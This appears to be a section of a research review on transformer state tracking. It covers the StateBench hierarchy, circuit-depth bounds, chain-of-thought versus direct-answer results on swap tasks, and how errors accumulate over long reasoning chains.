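Short lists don't test depth, because a model with dozens of layers can combine many swaps in one pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the longest computation between readable tokens has grown slowly in openly available models, mostly in line with the number of layers. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even a factor of two can matter, since doubling the layers from 12 to 24 let Merrill and Sabharwal's models handle lists of permutations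 from A5 more than five times as long.

Many commercial models also write a chain of thought that users can't see, and each token in it adds a forward pass. A tight cap on output length leaves little room for written steps, but it doesn't enforce a single pass. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) capped most direct answers at 32 tokens and acknowledged that a model could still use up to 32 passes. Designs such as Coconut, which feed vectors back instead of tokens, can compute over many passes without writing any text.

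The format of a task can also cause errors. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) first tried a swap task with five unlabelled boxes, and all the small models got almost every step wrong. The final version has four labelled boxes and restates each swap, so that it measures tracking rather than the ability to follow a format.

### Four kinds of assignment

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, in which models must give the final values of variables after a list of assignments. Its four levels differ in how an assignment can change a variable.

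| Level | Assignment | Example | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Sets a constant | let x = 4 | Any assignment to x |
| Aperiodic | Overwrites the value | x = 4, later x = 2 | The last assignment to x |
| Soluble (solvable) | Changes the value by a given amount | x = 4, later x = x + 3 | The last fixed value and every increment after it |
| General finite | Swaps two variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | Every swap that moved the value now in x |

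Each level includes the ones above it. In terms of Krohn and Rhodes's theorem, r-trivial problems need only memory cells that change once, aperiodic problems need cells that can be overwritten, and soluble problems also need modular counters. The last level allows non-soluble groups such as A5.

The generator first writes a general finite problem, which mixes swaps with 1 to 64 assignments of fixed values. It then derives the other three versions by replacing some assignments. All four therefore have the same number of variables and the same positions for the assignments. The lists contain up to 64,000 assignments, so the longest consist almost entirely of swaps or increments.

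The problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. Swaps of up to four objects generate only solvable groups, so a general finite problem goes beyond the solvable level only if it has 8 or 16 variables.

### What the theory predicts for each level

The StateBench paper proves that transformers with log precision and averaging hard attention can solve every soluble problem. Averaging hard attention is an idealised form of attention in which a head averages equally over all positions tied for the highest score. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can solve a general finite problem outside the soluble level at every input length.

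The proof builds a block of layers for each part in the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition and stacks the blocks. A memory cell takes one layer, in which a head finds the most recent write. A counter modulo a prime p takes eight layers and works as follows:

1. For each number r from 1 to p − 1, a head counts how many of the inputs so far equal r.
2. Further layers find the remainder of each count modulo p.
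3. Feed-forward networks multiply each remainder by its r, add the results and take the remainder once more.

For example, the list 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 2 contains two 1s and three 2s. Modulo 3, these counts are 2 and 0, so the result is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2. The full sum, 8, also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The model counts each number separately because the method for finding remainders works only for values no larger than the current position, and the full sum can be larger than that.

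A4 × Z5 breaks down into four counters, so 32 layers are enough for lists of any length. The construction by Liu, Ash and colleagues also has constant depth, but its networks must be wider for longer lists.

These results depend on precision and the type of attention. No one yet knows whether ordinary softmax attention with log precision can solve all soluble problems. Softmax transformers can't solve even all aperiodic problems when only the sums inside attention have higher precision. Researchers expect transformers to generalise to longer inputs mainly on the smaller class of problems that these more limited transformers can solve, so a model could learn a soluble task at its training lengths and still fail on longer lists.

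### Models trained on StateBench

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. The transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic tasks well at the training lengths. Without position codes, accuracy on these tasks fell as soon as lists were longer than those in training. With rotary position codes, a common type, accuracy held until lists reached about ten times the training length. The transformers didn't fully learn the general finite task even at the training lengths.

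The researchers also trained Gated DeltaNet, a version of the recurrent DeltaNet that can let its whole state fade. It was perfect on the first three levels at every length. On general finite problems, the version whose updates can exactly swap two values stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. The version without exact swaps learned the problems at the training lengths but got worse immediately beyond them.

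The second version's success on soluble problems was unexpected because, according to earlier theory, such updates can't even alternate between two states. That theory assumes exact arithmetic. When values are rounded to two decimals, one such update turns (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16) and back, which is enough to compute parity. This example shows that the update can alternate in principle, but the trained models may not have used rounding this way.

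### Existing models on StateBench

Models that had not trained on the benchmark did worse. The open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, chose among five final states. Most did well on r-trivial problems, and the 7-billion-parameter models reached about 90% on aperiodic ones. On general finite problems, every model scored at the guessing rate of 20% at every length, even on the shortest lists, of around ten assignments. Combining ten assignments in pairs takes only four rounds, so limited depth is an unlikely cause of this failure.

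Problem format had a large effect on these models' scores. Each problem appeared in six formats, including program code, instructions for spreadsheet cells, and sentences about "special magic numbers" scattered through an essay. On r-trivial problems, small models were nearly perfect with the magic numbers but close to chance with the spreadsheet cells. The reported scores use each model's best format, so they understate how much performance depends on format. The paper doesn't report how format affected the frontier models.

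Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to write out the final state rather than choose it from a list of options, so chance accuracy was close to zero. They did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general finite problems, their accuracy dropped to chance once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, or hundreds to thousands of assignments.

The paper describes them as reasoning models but doesn't state whether they could write a chain of thought in this test, or how long it could be. The results therefore can't distinguish a limit on a single pass from mistakes in a long chain.

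The difference between levels doesn't match the depth limit either. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, that limit falls between soluble and general finite problems, but the models failed on both. Differences in sensitivity fit the results better. In the median r-trivial or aperiodic problem, changing a variable's value could affect the result at only 8% of steps, compared with about 75% at the two harder levels. The harder problems also contain long chains of dependent updates, so even a model that writes out its steps has more chances to make a mistake.

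### Frontier models without a visible chain

Some frontier models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 98.5% of these problems correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%. The failure of Bai and colleagues' small models on this task therefore doesn't extend to these much larger models.

The researchers also inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on a second arithmetic task from 51.0% to 61.7%. Like a row of dots, this filler adds width but not depth. The GPT-5.5 result is less certain because its interface doesn't let researchers force an immediate answer by writing the start of the reply. The researchers also warn that selection effects may have influenced GPT-5.5's score.

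Questions that combine two facts can be harder for a model than long multiplication. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on questions that require following one link to a person and then retrieving that person's birth year. Most models scored close to the guessing rate of 33.3%. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

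Large language models can fail to combine two facts even though two lookups need very little depth, so the difficulty must have another cause. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Both cases take two lookups, so how a model has stored the facts matters as well as the number of steps. One possible reason is that a model can use the second fact only if it is stored in a later layer than the one that retrieves the first.

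Kurtulush compared direct answers with written chains of reasoning on standard benchmarks, using two Qwen-2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored 14% to 40% when answering directly and 74% to 94% with a chain. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, a chain added at most 5 percentage points. The accuracy of direct answers fell as problems required more steps, while accuracy with a chain stayed about the same.

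This pattern is compatible with a depth limit but isn't evidence for the TC0 bound. Kurtulush classes GSM8K as P-complete, but GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, and a fixed number of simple steps needs only a fixed number of layers.

### Four boxes and one altered step

Xin tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 1,800 problems. Each problem gives an arrangement of four letters in four boxes and a list of 2 to 24 swaps. In the direct condition, the model may write only the final arrangement. In the chain condition, it writes the arrangement after every swap.

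| Model | Direct, 2 swaps | Direct, 4 or more swaps | Chain, 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 4.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.3% | 5.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 3.7% | 42.0% |

Guessing at random among the 24 possible arrangements gives 4.2% accuracy. Every list has an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the arrangements, so a model that used this fact could score 8.3%. Without a chain of thought, none of the models reached 8.3% on lists of four or more swaps.

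A fixed-depth transformer can express a solution for four boxes and any number of swaps, because the permutation group S4 is solvable. For four swaps, even combining them in pairs takes only two rounds. The 12-layer Pythia models trained by Li, Guo and Andreas were almost perfect on lists of about 100 permutations. The much larger models in Xin's study probably fail at four swaps because general training hasn't taught them to combine swaps internally. The tests that He and colleagues ran on Qwen3 without chain of thought also suggest this.

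In the edited condition, the model receives the beginning of a chain in which one arrangement is wrong, and continues it. Suppose the correct row is B A C D, but the chain gives D A C B, and the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the written row continues with D A B C, while one that corrects the mistake writes B A D C.

Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters carried the altered row through to the final answer in 16% to 18% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for the 14-billion-parameter models. No model corrected the mistake in more than 6% of cases. The larger models therefore relied almost entirely on the latest written state.

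Larger models followed edits more often mostly because they were better at tracking, since a model that can't apply the remaining swaps can't follow an edit either. The rate at which a model followed edits had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of its unedited steps. To allow for this, Xin looked only at problems in which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, and larger models still followed edits more often. From 4 billion parameters upwards, fine-tuning after pretraining made almost no difference.

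### How errors build up over a long chain

Even a low error rate adds up over a long chain. If errors are independent, Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 85% on 24 swaps corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per swap. At that rate, its accuracy would fall to 50% at about 100 swaps.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the error rate itself rises as a chain gets longer. They tested twelve models on puzzles in which the model must turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 objects into another by swapping neighbouring objects. Accuracy fell to 50% when the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. This point was 22 swaps for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 31 for o3-mini. Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

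GPT-4o's fitted error rate is 0.02 + 0.001d at step d, which matches its measured accuracy of 78% at 10 swaps and 34% at 30. A constant error rate that gives 78% at 10 swaps would give 47% at 30, so accuracy falls faster than it would with a constant error rate.

However, chain length may not be the cause. Any arrangement of eight objects can be turned into any other in at most 28 neighbouring swaps, so every puzzle that needs more swaps has 12 or 16 objects and a longer state to copy. The model must also choose the swaps, whereas the cup puzzle supplies them. About a third of the failed attempts ended too early or looped, which may be a failure of search rather than tracking.

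Guo and colleagues also compared the states a model wrote with the states its own swaps would have produced, which removes the effect of choosing bad swaps. The overlap was 83% for puzzles of length 5, 23% for length 30 and 4% for length 50. The models were therefore losing track of the state as well as choosing the wrong swaps.

Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, which they think spreads over more positions as the chain grows, making the current state harder to retrieve. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out (correlations of −0.68 to −0.74). But both change with chain length, so they could be correlated even if neither caused the other. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread explains only about 11% of the increase in errors. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the relevant tokens, which they didn't measure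 separately.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solved puzzles raised its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which they interpret as a sign of an architectural limit. But 5,000 puzzles is a small training set for this kind of task. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained on far more examples tracked 128 permutations from A5 perfectly with a written chain of thought, and Qwen3-14B made almost no mistakes over 24 swaps of four boxes. A limit of 19 to 31 steps therefore can't apply to transformers in general.

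The circuit bounds don't predict such a limit either, because they apply to a single pass. The depth limit predicts failure on long lists when a model doesn't write out its steps, although poor training can also cause this failure. When a model fails despite writing out every step, accumulated error is the more likely cause, and it affects solvable and non-solvable groups alike. If the frontier models on StateBench did write out their steps, one error per thousand updates would make about half of their answers wrong after 700 updates and 98% after 4,000.
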